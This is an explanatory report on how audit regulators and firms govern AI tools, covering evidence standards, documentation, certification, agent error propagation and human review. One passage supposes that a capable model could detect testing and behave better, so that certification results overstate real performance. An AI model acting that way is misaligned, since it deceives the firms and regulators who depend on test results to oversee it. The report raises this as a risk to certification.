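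Under the draft ISA 520, auditors could use a prediction as evidence only if it were precise enough to detect a misstatement. Suppose a model predicts the manufacturer's revenue from fuel use and shipping volumes, and is typically wrong by £10 million. The auditor couldn't use it to rule out a £6 million error. The auditor would also have to investigate any difference between the predicted and recorded amounts above a threshold. That threshold could not exceed performance materiality, which auditors set below materiality to leave room for errors they haven't found.

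Comments are open until 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for final standards, and the board proposes that they take effect at least 18 months after approval. If the board keeps to this schedule, auditors will first apply the new rules to the 2030 accounts of companies whose financial year is the calendar year.

New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) has said that it expects to adopt the final standards unless it finds compelling reasons to change them. In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), the XRB says it expects clearer judgments about evidence and better support for audits that use technology. It also expects extra work in some audits, and proportionately higher costs for small firms, which have fewer specialists. The XRB is inviting auditors to test the proposals in the field. The IAASB is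 running a separate survey of investors and lenders, with a section on technology, and plans to post the responses on its website (IAASB, 2026).

### What goes on the audit file

An auditor who relies on an AI output must also record why. The FRC's *AI in audit* (June 2025) gives the fullest advice on this in the UK. The FRC added guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026.

The 2025 guidance divides the record between the firm's central files and the file for each audit, as this simplified version shows:

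| | The firm can keep centrally | The team may need to record on the audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and the type of technology behind it | What the tool does, in brief, and how it helps to assess risk or obtain evidence |
| Suitability | The conditions for using it | How this audit met those conditions, including how the team made sure the input was complete and accurate |
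| Development and approval | Choice of model, data used in training and testing, steps in certification | Evidence that the firm approved the tool for this audit |
| Version and settings | Dates on which the firm approved and retired each version | The version, any changes to its settings, and the data or prompts that the team entered |
| Results | Training on how to interpret them and avoid automation bias | How the team used them to reach a judgment or choose further work |

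The more widely a firm uses a tool across its audits, the more of the record it can keep centrally. For example, if the firm's software allows only the latest approved version, the audit team may not need to note the version number. Keeping records centrally avoids thousands of copies of the same description, but the audit file alone may not show whether the tool works. Anyone checking this, including the oversight board's inspectors, also has to look at the firm's central records.

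Those records may have gaps when a firm buys the tool from a vendor. Vendors often keep product details secret, so the FRC accepts that a firm may rely on an independent assurance opinion about the tool. If the vendor updates the tool continuously, without version numbers, the firm should document how it ensures the tool remains suitable.

The guidance lets a team that has run a tool several times decide whether to record the key aspects of every run or only the last one. Recording only the last run is reasonable if the first attempt used the wrong file. But if a team rewords its question until a model's answer supports management's estimate, the earlier answers are contradictory evidence, and recording only the last run would hide them.

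The guidance also treats tools that carry out audit procedures differently from other tools, such as chatbots that explain the firm's methods and software that drafts audit documents. The team may not have to mention these other tools if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the opinion without knowing about them. That seems fine in most cases, just as auditors don't need to record using a spellchecker. It is more of a problem when the software drafts a conclusion, because a later reader can't tell whether the auditor reasoned towards it or accepted it from a model.

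### What counts as an explanation

The FRC wants tools to be "appropriately explainable" but does not expect auditors to understand the inner workings of a neural network. It defines explainability as how far people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, and it accepts approximate, after-the-fact explanations that relate the tool's inputs to its outputs.

One method it mentions, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide a result among the factors that produced it. Suppose a typical journal entry has a risk score of 10. An unusual amount alone would raise the score to 30, a late-night posting alone to 20, and both together to 80. The amount adds 20 points if it is counted first (from 10 to 30) and 60 if it is counted second (from 20 to 80), for an average of 40. The posting time adds 10 or 50, for an average of 30. The averages add up to the full 70-point rise and show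 the auditor that the amount mattered somewhat more. Another method, LIME, makes small changes to the entry, measures the effect on the score and fits a simple formula to the results.

The FRC uses a fictional retailer to show why such an explanation is useful. The retailer's auditor uses a tool that combines an AI model with fixed rules. The model flags some entries because their values are unusual for entries with the same description at that time of day. The team finds that the values are correct, then realises that the unflagged entries with that description might be the odd ones. Those turn out to be genuine transactions with the wrong description. Without the explanation, the team might have cleared the flagged entries and stopped.

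An explanation of this kind shows what moved the score, but not whether the score was right. It also helps most with the entries a tool flags, because nobody is likely to ask for the reasons behind a million low scores. For the low-scoring entries, the team needs evidence of how often the tool misses entries it should have flagged.

A language model can give reasons for its answer, but they may not describe how it reached that answer. For audit purposes, a link to the relevant clause is often better, because the auditor can check it without knowing anything about the model. Similarly, the FRC says a team that checks all of a language model's research against the cited sources may need to document less about the tool. Checking sources this way doesn't cover anything the model overlooked.

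### How the Australian and American guidance compares

The AUASB's web page *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025), issued a month after the FRC's guidance, is stricter about explanation. It advises auditors to understand and review the data and logic a model uses, and recommends that the tool produce an audit trail showing both. Documentation should also let another professional understand the logic. The page acknowledges that AI tools may be black boxes, that their logic can change, and that reviewing the code or repeating the work may be impossible.

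A firm could probably satisfy the FRC with a neural network and SHAP explanations. It is less clear that this would meet the guidance on the Australian page, because SHAP describes the effect of each input but not the logic connecting the inputs to the output. Neither document is binding, so the difference may have little practical effect for now, but it would matter considerably if either board made its advice mandatory.

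The AUASB gives more specific advice than the FRC on what to do when a tool doesn't work as well as expected. It suggests leaving time for other procedures, and considering running the tool alongside them in its first year on an audit. If the company being audited uses AI to produce an important figure, the vendor won't let the auditor see the logic and data behind it, and no other procedure provides enough evidence, the auditor may have to report a limitation on the scope of the audit. Because AI makes it easier to forge documents, the AUASB also suggests relying more on confirmations obtained directly from third parties.

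In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US professional body for accountants, issued a practice aid on AI. *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) reports that one section explains how AI differs from conventional automation and how the quality, completeness and diversity of data affect its reliability. The other covers firms' quality management and the skills of audit teams. Engagement partners should understand the tools their teams use, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them properly. Of the three, the practice aid puts the most weight on the partner. Partners may be in a good position to judge whether a tool suits the audit, but they usually can't tell how well it works.

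### Whether AI needs its own requirements

The IAASB has concluded that the best way to keep standards robust while technology changes quickly is to write principles that name no technology. Audit firms have pressed for the same approach. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents firms that audit US public companies, argued in its response to the 2022 draft that a standard has to be "sufficiently principles-based" to last. It wanted auditors to judge how persuasive the evidence is overall, whatever type of procedure produced it, and thought this would encourage innovation (CAQ, 2023).

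The timetables support this argument. The PCAOB began its research in 2017, and its amendments first apply to 2026 accounts. If a rule about the AI of 2026 also took nine years, it would first apply to 2035 accounts.

It would also be hard to decide which tools an AI rule covers. The FRC's guidance includes traditional machine learning as well as language models. The Australian page describes AI tools as using criteria that the tools themselves may change. One model in the FRC's example stops learning before auditors use it, so it counts as AI under the FRC's guidance but arguably not under the Australian description.

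Canada's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AASB, 2023) asked for explicit requirements on automated tools. It wanted auditors to consider the data going into a tool and whether the tool works as designed, and to evaluate whether its output meets the purpose of the procedure. It also wanted a definition of automated tools. The case for explicit requirements is that under a general duty to evaluate reliability, an auditor can write that a tool seemed reliable without having looked at any of these things, and an inspector would find it hard to point to a broken rule.

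The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), which oversees the IAASB, takes a middle position. It welcomes principles, but PIOB (2026) also called for clear and enforceable standards and urged the IAASB to ask regulators what they have found in inspections about over-reliance on tools. Enforceable standards matter because much of the detailed advice on AI is unenforceable. The FRC assesses firms against its standards, not its AI guidance, and the guides that the IAASB is preparing will add no requirements either.

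Vague rules can also discourage firms from using good tools. The IAASB heard that leaders of smaller firms hesitate to buy AI tools because they can't get enough information from vendors and fear scrutiny from regulators. More specific rules might reassure them by making clear how much checking is enough, or put them off further if the checks are expensive.

A related disagreement is whether the standards should ever require auditors to use technology. The standards don't explicitly require auditors to consider whether a procedure needs it. The IAASB gives examples where an auditor may struggle without it, such as checking crypto transactions on a blockchain or auditing a large bank's estimates of future loan losses. It also notes that better tools may lead investors to expect more from reasonable assurance. If software can match every December invoice with a dispatch record in minutes, an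 auditor who tests 59 of them and misses the £6 million will find that harder to explain.

I think the IAASB is right to keep the names of technologies out of its requirements, but its principles leave a gap. In the example of the 400 contracts, a model that catches 90% of the clauses and one that catches 60% can produce the same list. Both lists could pass a reliability evaluation if auditors only trace each entry back to its contract. A standard could require auditors to estimate how much a tool misses whenever they rely on the items it did not flag. That rule would apply to a spreadsheet filter, an isolation forest and a language model, so it would not need rewriting for each new kind of tool.

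## How a firm tests an AI tool before its auditors rely on it

An audit team sees a tool's output for only one company, so it can rarely measure for itself how much the tool misses. To measure this, someone has to run the tool on enough carefully read documents to give a useful result. If the tool finds the return clause in each of 29 test contracts, the tester can be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of such clauses in similar contracts.

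A firm can test an AI tool once and use the result across thousands of audits. The large firms call this process certification. They evaluate and test a tool, then approve it for a stated use. The auditors who use the tool mostly trust the firm's conclusion that it works.

### What the quality management standards require

ISQM 1, the IAASB's standard on how firms manage quality, requires a firm to set objectives, identify what could stop it from meeting them, respond to those risks and monitor whether its responses work. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) explains that, under the UK version of the standard, a firm needs objectives for how it obtains or develops, implements, maintains and uses its tools. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) has members from 56 jurisdictions. Its *Use of technology in audits* (2025) interprets the standard as requiring firms to have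 policies or procedures to ensure that every tool, including AI, works as intended and gives reliable outputs.

Firms have chosen to meet ISQM 1 by certifying their AI tools. The standard does not prescribe a certification process or a number of test cases, so each firm decides how demanding to make its certification.

ISA 220 (Revised) makes the engagement partner responsible for quality on the individual audit. The partner can depend on the firm's certification of a tool, as on the rest of the firm's quality system, unless there is reason for doubt. If the firm has tested its contract tool only on contracts in English, and half of the manufacturer's contracts are in German, the partner shouldn't rely on the tool for the German ones without further work.

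Certification doesn't shift the blame if something goes wrong. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), published in March with the regulator's guidance on generative and agentic AI, stresses that firms and the individuals who sign audits remain accountable. A partner may therefore have to answer for a tool that someone else tested.

In the US, the PCAOB's QC 1000, as adopted in 2024, also makes firms responsible for the technology their auditors use. It takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than the board first planned, and replaces standards that the PCAOB took over from the accounting profession in 2003.

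### Three ways an AI tool can harm an audit

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) was the first guidance on this subject from any audit regulator. It is for the central teams that build tools and write the firm's audit methods, and it divides the risks to audit quality into three groups.

**Deficient output** is a wrong or incomplete answer from the tool. A language model may invent information, leave something out, distort a meaning, reason badly or contradict itself. The error may also come from the documents or instructions people give it. For example, an auditor might upload last year's memo about the company without noticing that part of it is out of date. Or a firm might ask a tool to assess each of a company's controls separately and then combine the results. The tool could follow those instructions correctly and still overstate how good the controls are, because nobody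 asked it to check whether several of them share a weakness.

**Misuse of output** means that the auditor misunderstands a correct answer. The FRC's example is a tool that looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarises only those sections. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the full contracts may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

Some evidence suggests that misuse is common. In IFIAR's 2024 survey, 31% of member regulators reported cases of auditors not using a tool as intended, up from 29% a year earlier. Misinterpreted results were among the most frequent findings on technology. These percentages are shares of regulators, not of audits, and they mostly concern older data analysis, since IFIAR members had seen little AI in the audits they inspected.

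**Non-compliant methodology** is the risk that an audit doesn't meet the standards because the firm's instructions are inadequate, even though the tool works and the auditor follows them. A tool that scores every sale examines more sales than sample testing does, but it gives weaker evidence about each one. If a firm told its teams to stop testing samples because the tool had scored every sale, all of its audits could fall short of the standards even if neither the tool nor the staff made an error.

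The FRC does not expect firms to eliminate deficient outputs. It accepts that a firm may tolerate more of them if the AI procedure still leaves audit risk lower than the alternative would. Suppose a traditional test catches a material misstatement 80% of the time. An AI procedure catches it 98% of the time when the output is sound and 50% of the time when it is deficient. If the output is deficient on one audit in ten, the AI procedure catches

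0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50% = 93.2%

of material misstatements. It remains the better choice until more than 37.5% of its outputs are deficient. The calculation is only as good as the firm's estimate of how often the output is deficient, which is why testing matters.

### How errors grow between components

Many AI tools combine a language model with other software, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that reads scanned documents. An agent may call the same model dozens of times for different parts of a job. The FRC describes three ways such a combination can fail even if each component seems to work well. The example of the manufacturer's December sales illustrates them.

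Amplification occurs when a later step magnifies a small error from an earlier one. An agent might misread one ambiguous date, conclude that the warehouse writes the month first, and then read 2,000 dispatch notes that way.

Information distortion occurs when the meaning changes a little at each step, even though every component does its job. For example, a contract allows the customer to return unsold goods for 90 days. A summary of the contract mentions "limited return rights", a summary of all the contracts mentions "some variation in return terms", and the final memo describes the terms as broadly standard. Each summary is defensible, but the memo omits a clause that affects revenue.

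An interface failure occurs when components don't communicate as intended. If one program exports amounts in thousands of pounds and the next reads them as pounds, £6 million of sales becomes £6,000 and falls below the level at which anyone would check it.

These problems get worse when a task has many steps. If an agent takes ten steps, gets each one right 98% of the time and never corrects an earlier mistake, it completes the task correctly about 82% of the time. If a check after each step caught and fixed half of the errors, this would rise to about 90%.

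The FRC pays particular attention to the orchestrator, the model that plans an agent's work and passes tasks to the other components. The orchestrator may leave out part of the goal, or attribute a conclusion to a component that never reached it. Its version of the goal can also change during a long job as it repeatedly compresses the original instructions to save space. Giving the orchestrator more freedom makes the system more flexible and usually riskier.

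### Four kinds of safeguard

The FRC groups the safeguards into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. A firm can use more of one and less of another. For example, if auditors write their own prompts, the firm's central tests are a weaker guide to their results, so those results need closer human review.

Design includes the choice of model and how the system divides the work. Giving a model one part of a task at a time lets it use more computation on each part, and lets a person or program check the result before the next part begins. Ordinary software with fixed rules can reject an answer that cites no source or falls outside a plausible range. Rules can also require an agent to get an auditor's permission before certain actions. Removing unnecessary steps also helps, because an error can grow with each step.

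Staff education covers when to use a tool, how to prompt it and where testing showed it to be weak. Governance means the firm's policies on the same matters, such as requiring auditors to choose prompts from a library that specialists have written and tested.

People can review the work at the end or, with an agent, at control points along the way. The FRC wants reviewers who know enough to spot a mistake, and suggests that they may need to form their own view and compare it with the tool's output. This safeguard works only if people notice errors in fluent text, and researchers have tested whether they do.

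Some practitioners thought the guidance too thin on this point. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the UK accountancy body ICAEW, Daniel Clark complained that automation bias was "buried in just a single paragraph". Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, was exaggerating slightly. The guidance mentions automation bias in several places, but only briefly, while its advice on designing systems runs for pages. Ian Pay, also of ICAEW, pointed out that smaller firms lack the specialist teams the FRC has in mind.

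### Certifying a tool for one use

The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use. Approval to summarise board minutes doesn't extend to drafting conclusions about revenue, even if the same model does both. The firm decides how widely to define each use. A broad definition means fewer certifications, but each needs more testing to give the same confidence.

A tool's average accuracy can hide poor performance on some types of client. Suppose a firm tests a tool on 100 contracts that each contain a return clause, and the tool finds 90 of the clauses. It finds 78 of the 80 in manufacturers' contracts, but only 12 of the 20 in software companies' contracts. An auditor of a software company who relied on the overall figure of 90% would be using a tool that misses about 40% of the return clauses in such contracts.

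For most software, a firm can examine the input data, the logic and the results. With a language model, it usually can't examine much of the first two, because the vendor may not share the training data and there may be no way to evaluate the model's internal logic. The FRC says this may affect how much testing the firm should do, but doesn't regard it as a reason to reject the model. The firm can still inspect the fixed prompts, the documents the tool draws on and the order in which the components run.

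Testing the outputs is therefore more important. The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, extreme cases and cases designed to expose known weaknesses, such as overconfidence. It also recommends varying the test cases widely, because it is hard to predict where an opaque model will do badly. Someone has to read many of the results to judge them, since two good summaries of the same meeting minutes may differ in almost every sentence. Written criteria make these judgments more consistent.

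The FRC sets no pass mark. How many errors a firm can accept depends on how serious they are, how much review will follow and what the auditor will use the output for. This is reasonable, because a tool used to suggest questions for management can be wrong much more often than one used to choose which contracts nobody will read. But two firms can therefore certify the same tool on very different evidence, and an outsider learns little about a tool's error rate from knowing only that it is certified.

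Before full certification, a firm may release a tool to a few teams, which gives it results from real companies. Those teams often still carry out the usual procedures in full, as KPMG did in Project Exponential.

### Vendors, updates and outside assurance

The FRC says a firm may choose to certify a tool again if an update materially alters its performance, the firm puts it to a different use, problems arise in practice, new rules are introduced, or time has passed since the last certification. IFIAR also wants firms to consider recertification when the underlying model changes.

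A firm needs many test contracts to tell whether an update has made a tool worse. Suppose the old version misses 3% of return clauses and the new one misses 6%. In a fresh test of 100 contracts, there is about a one in seven chance that the new version will miss three or fewer and look no worse than before. The firm learns more by running both versions on the same contracts, because it can then read every contract on which they differ. If a vendor updates its model every few weeks, a firm needs either an automated set of tests or an agreement that lets it keep the old version for a while.

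Outside assurance may help when a firm can't see how a vendor trains, tests and updates its model. An independent professional with access to the vendor's systems could report on this. The FRC notes that a firm may still run its own tests for the way it uses the tool. A vendor's model could do well on general reading tests but badly on amendments to construction contracts. Further training by the audit firm also changes the model, which can undermine any reliance on the vendor's testing.

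Existing checks on vendors mostly covered controls, data security and confidentiality. All six firms in the FRC's 2025 review examined these, often with questionnaires or assurance reports, but good security doesn't show how often a model misses a clause. Clark wanted the FRC to advise firms on what to ask vendors, because most AI in auditing arrives as a new feature of a product the firm already uses. Useful questions would include which documents the vendor tested the feature on, how many errors it found and how much notice it gives of updates.

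### Using one model to review another

The FRC also suggests having one language model review the work of another. Models differ in their abilities and biases, so the reviewer may notice something the first model missed. The reviewer's comments can go back to the first model for a second attempt, or the system can send the answer to a person. The FRC thinks even a model reviewing its own work can be useful if the prompt gives it different priorities, such as looking for omissions.

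Having a second model review the first model's work is cheap and probably useful, especially for catching slips that a second reading would reveal. It adds less confidence if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses 10 of the 100 return clauses in a test set. If their misses were unrelated, only about one clause would get past both. If the reviewer misses half of the clauses that the first model missed, five would get past both.

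During certification, a firm can run both models on the same test set and count the errors they share. The guidance doesn't call for this count, but without it, a firm can't treat the second model as an independent check. Researchers who have measured how much models' errors overlap have found reasons for caution.

### Board minutes: a person still reads them

The FRC works through examples of two fictional tools. One summarises a company's board minutes, which auditors read early in an audit to learn what has happened and where the risks are.

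The tool first divides the minutes into sections and gives each a fixed label. A language model then summarises each meeting separately, identifies themes across all the meetings, and combines the results. It must cite the labelled section that supports each statement, include matters whose relevance is unclear, and add nothing that isn't in the minutes. The auditor doesn't write the prompts. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and improves the prompts when it finds mistakes.

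The auditor still reads the minutes. The summary helps the auditor decide which parts need close attention, and may include something easy to miss, such as a dispute mentioned briefly at five meetings. If the summary omits a lawsuit, the auditor has a good chance of finding it in the minutes. The firm can therefore certify a tool that makes some mistakes, and says it would have accepted fewer if nobody had to read the minutes.

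The fictional firm considered a more complex system that might have made a full reading unnecessary. It decided against it because it was too uncertain whether current models could be consistent enough, and because it judged human reading a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. The design it chose is cautious and can't save much reading time. It also leaves open how carefully people read a document after seeing a confidently worded summary of it.

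### Contract review: nobody checks each classification

The other tool chooses which sales contracts an auditor will test in detail. It looks for terms that make revenue harder to record correctly, gives each contract a risk score and selects those above a threshold.

A language model finds and labels simple risk indicators, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit. For indicators that require judgment, such as whether a company delivers a service gradually or all at once, the model extracts the relevant passages and then evaluates them in a separate step. It can refer a passage to the auditor when its evaluation is uncertain. A calculator outside the language model adds up the score.

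Suppose a contract scores 30 points for a refund clause, 25 for a payment that depends on later events, and 15 for being long, and the threshold for testing is 50. A short contract with both the refund clause and the payment term scores 55, so the auditor tests it. If the model misses the refund clause, the score falls to 25 and the contract isn't selected for testing.

The auditor checks whether the overall result fits what the team knows about the company, but doesn't check how the tool classified each contract. The FRC therefore treats the tool's performance in testing as a good proxy for its performance on real audits. That is true only if the test contracts resemble the company's own, so the firm also has criteria for which companies and contracts the tool suits.

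Accurate reading is only part of what the firm has to establish. The indicators must also point to real risk, the weights must be sensible and the threshold must be low enough. Suppose that 40 of the manufacturer's 400 contracts, each worth £500,000, have wrongly recorded revenue. With perfect reading, 34 of the 40 would score above the threshold. The model gets 90% of those right, so about 31 reach the auditor, whose tests catch 95% of them:

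34 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 29

Eleven contracts worth £5.5 million go undetected. A model that read perfectly would raise the number found from 29 to about 32. Lowering the threshold to pass 38 of the 40 contracts instead of 34 would have about the same effect, although the auditor would have to test more contracts. A firm that looked only for a better model could overlook the cheaper option of lowering the threshold.

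In the FRC's example, specialists set the weights from experience, and the certification team tests them on real and hypothetical contracts. The firm then compares the tool with its existing ways of choosing risky items and sets the threshold to give the assurance it needs. The FRC gives no figures for these steps. It says the main risk to the firm's methodology is overestimating the tool's effectiveness, because teams would then do too little other work.

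The example has two weak points. The model refers a passage to a person only when it is unsure, so its confident mistakes are not referred. The firm also tells auditors to watch for signs that the unselected contracts are riskier than expected, but they look for those signs while testing the selected ones. Testing a few low-scoring contracts at random would check for that risk more directly, and could also give the firm a running estimate of what the tool misses. Testing ten on each of 100 audits a year would give it 1,000 results.

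### Limits that models have outgrown

The FRC attributes language models' errors to four basic limits, but parts of that account are already out of date. It describes models as reproducing patterns "without true understanding of meaning, context or logic", and as often weak at calculation for the same reason. Leading models can now prove new theorems in research mathematics, whether or not they understand them, so a firm can no longer assume that a task is beyond AI because it takes many steps of careful logic.

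The other limits have changed less. A model still depends on its training data for whatever it doesn't look up, and it can take in only so much text at once, although the amount has grown. Skill at mathematics also doesn't show that a model will find every return clause in 400 contracts. The FRC's advice on testing still applies because it relies on measured errors, not on a theory of why they happen. But firms should repeat the tests with newer models before accepting old conclusions, including the fictional firm's decision that someone must read all the board minutes.

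More capable models may also create a problem that the FRC doesn't list. If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better when it does, its test results will overstate how well it works on real audits. This could do more damage than occasional invented facts, because certification depends heavily on test results.

### What the FRC found at the six largest firms

In June 2025 the FRC published its review of certification, which covered the UK firms of BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. The review relied on the firms' answers, their policy documents and a small sample of tools. The FRC requested this evidence in April 2024 and met the firms that summer, so the evidence was about a year old at publication.

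The review covered software that auditors use to assess risk or obtain evidence. It excluded general productivity tools and software that helps run the firm's quality management system. At the time, the firms were using generative AI only in productivity tools such as chatbots, so the review shows how they certified data analysis and some machine learning, but not how they certify language models that produce audit evidence.

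Most firms had well-established processes, though some had not written them down as formal policies. Practice varied on the details:

| Practice | Firms out of six |
|---|---|
| Tests whether a tool works as intended before central approval | 6 |
| Assesses the supporting IT controls in the certification record | 3 |
| States the tool's limits or restrictions in the certification record | 2 |
| Has each tool's owner confirm every year whether it has changed | 2 |
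| Recertifies every tool at least once every three years | 1 |
| Formally measures the tools' effect on audit quality | 0 |

The firms counted how many teams used their more popular tools, mainly to manage software licences. They had no formal way of finding out whether those audits were better. Certification can show that a tool does what its designers intended, but a firm needs evidence from finished audits to learn whether the tool helps auditors find misstatements. The FRC encouraged firms to develop ways of measuring this and noted that some already considered tools when they investigated the causes of poor audits.

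Some older tools had never been formally certified. Some firms exempted tools that only a few teams used, leaving those teams to assess them. Firms generally relied on a tool's owner to notice when a change called for recertification. They also acknowledged that their processes might not cover the extra risks of AI. They were planning changes, which the FRC urged them to make as soon as possible.

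Responsibility could also be unclear within the large international networks. Some UK firms repeated at least part of the certification for tools from their global network, while others did no extra testing. IFIAR found that it was sometimes unclear whether the network that built a tool or the national firm that used it was supposed to monitor the tool's performance, so each might assume that the other was doing it.

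Public evidence of what has changed since then is limited. In late 2025, participants at IAASB events described firms that test riskier tools more heavily, monitor them continuously and have procedures for reporting odd behaviour, though practices varied widely between firms. Matching testing to risk would be progress, because in 2024 most of the six firms put all centrally certified tools through the same process. IFIAR (2026) published a further report on technology in April, but cautioned that it was not a comprehensive assessment of how effective the tools are. EY and KPMG have greatly expanded their use of AI since the review, but have not published error rates.

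### The IAASB's guides

The IAASB began its own work on the subject in June 2025. According to its *Technology Quality Management Workstream*, the board started from the assumption that the existing standards were adequate for AI if it gave firms some additional support. It then held eight roundtables with 243 participants, including auditors, regulators, investors and academics.

The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants largely considered the standards ISQM 1 and ISA 220 a strong foundation, but found them hard to apply to tools that are opaque, change over time or give different answers to the same question. They wanted help deciding whether a tool is fit for purpose, monitoring it and supervising work done with it. They also wanted regulators in different countries to interpret the standards more consistently. Participants expected AI agents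 eventually to coordinate whole audits, and regarded human oversight as non-negotiable.

In December 2025 the board chose to write guidance without adding requirements. It argued that it could produce guidance faster than a new standard, update it as technology changes, and coordinate it with other bodies, including the board that sets ethical standards for accountants. It also thought guidance could suit firms of all sizes. These are good reasons, given how long the IAASB's new evidence rules are taking. But nobody can enforce the guidance, and the standards let each firm judge how much testing to do.

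A group of 17 outside experts advises on the guides. Seven come from large audit firms or their networks, and others come from the FRC, the PCAOB, software vendors and universities. The firms' experts know how certification works in practice, but they have an interest in keeping the expectations manageable. The regulators in the group may partly balance this.

The IAASB published the first guide in its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* on 11 November 2026. The guide defines an AI tool, describes its life cycle, sets out the duties of the firm and the audit team, and explains how firms can identify risks to quality. The guide on what a firm should do before it deploys a tool is due in January or February 2027, and the guide on using and overseeing tools during an audit is due in April or May. The last guide, due in July or August, will cover monitoring tools after deployment, the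 area where the six UK firms could show the least work.

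## Whether human reviewers catch an AI tool's mistakes

A certified tool still makes some mistakes, and both regulators and firms expect people to catch them. PwC, for example, relies on human oversight to control its audit AI, according to *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* (Cohn, 2026). Experiments suggest that people often accept wrong answers from AI and also often ignore right ones.

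### What a reviewer needs

When an AI agent prepares a working paper (the document that records an audit test and its result), a person usually reviews and signs it. The signature adds assurance only if the reviewer would probably have noticed a serious mistake.

Whether reviewers catch an AI tool's mistakes depends largely on whether they form an independent view. If an agent concludes that 2% of the £20 million that customers owe the manufacturer will go unpaid, a reviewer who starts from that figure can easily find reasons to support it. A reviewer who first looks at past losses and writes down a rough estimate has something to compare the agent's figure with. Psychologists call this kind of step cognitive forcing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure for accountants that draws on the idea, but warns that compulsory checks can become a formality,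 take up scarce time or make people cling to a mistaken first view. A firm might therefore reserve them for the few judgments that matter most.

The reviewer also needs the contracts and dispatch notes themselves, to catch anything the AI left out. These should be quick to get, because people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research in medicine.

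If a proper review of one working paper takes 30 minutes, reviewing 200 takes 100 hours. A budget of 25 hours leaves seven and a half minutes for each, which is enough to see that a paper is well written but probably not to find out whether it is right.

A reviewer who finds a problem must also be free to raise it, even if this delays the audit opinion and annoys the partner. Qi, Seidel and two co-authors studied engagement quality reviewers, who check an audit team's main judgments. When the reviewer and the partner had worked together before, audit quality was lower and regulators were more likely to take enforcement action, according to a summary by the AAA Auditing Section (2026), a group of auditing academics. The study wasn't about AI, but personal ties could also discourage a reviewer from questioning a working paper prepared by AI that the partner has already accepted.

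### Auditors who ignored good advice

Before language models became common, researchers worried that auditors would not use AI's advice at all. The best-known experiment on this is in *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022). An early version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports results for 170 audit seniors from the four largest firms, who had four years' experience on average.

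Each senior played the auditor of a fictional bank. The audit firm's own evidence suggested that the bank had set aside too little for bad loans, which would overstate its earnings by $28 million. Some participants read that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The evidence was otherwise identical. The experiment also varied how the bank had valued the property behind its loans, using either a structured method based on market data or the judgment of its staff. Participants then proposed a correction to the bank's figure. The averages, in millions of dollars, were:

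| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Bank used a structured method | Bank relied on staff judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | 19.8 | 22.1 |
| AI system | 11.2 | 19.9 |

When the bank used a structured method, auditors proposed a correction 43% smaller if the contrary evidence came from AI rather than a person. Researchers call this tendency to discount a computer's advice "algorithm aversion". When the bank did not use a structured method, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The structured method seems to have given the auditors a respectable reason to side with the bank, even though its management had used only the two most favourable of three price indices.

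The result is well known, but it depends on excluding 29 participants who answered basic questions about the case wrongly. When they are included, the effect of the AI source no longer differs significantly between the two conditions. Only 4% of participants had used AI on an audit, so the experiment mostly shows how auditors respond to a tool that is new to them.

Later studies looked at why auditors discount such advice. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) found signs of algorithm aversion when the explanation behind the advice was vague. Auditors also follow up fewer red flags from data analytics if they had no part in designing the tests, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*.

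Professional pride may matter too. In two experiments published in 2026, Peecher and three co-authors studied how experienced auditors responded to advice from specialists. Some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest (Gies Business, 2026). Auditors who saw AI skills as a personal weakness discounted the advice more as the specialist relied more on AI, and accepted more aggressive estimates from management. They were more receptive if they first wrote about their traditional skills. The researchers told the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that the exercise "isn't a panacea". It makes auditors more receptive to AI-supported advice in general, so it helps only when the advice is good.

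### Evidence on generative AI

An auditor using a language model often starts from a finished draft instead of a second opinion, which creates more opportunities for automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of this bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when an auditor accepts a contract term the model invented. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to, as when an auditor never looks for a clause missing from the model's list.

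No published experiment appears to have measured how often auditors accept a language model's mistakes. Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments on a related question in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* Auditors would either assess a bank's loan losses themselves or have generative AI do it. Both experiments would then measure the auditors' motivation, and the second would also measure how good their judgment is on a later task. Holmstrom and Peters expect handing the work to AI to reduce both, but they have no results yet.

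The audit experiments that have results are fairly encouraging. *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me* found that auditors with a generative AI chatbot were more likely to speak up about a real issue and less likely to speak up about one that didn't affect the audit. In another experiment, novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with it did best, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs*. These studies show that AI can improve an auditor's work, but not how well auditors catch the AI's errors.

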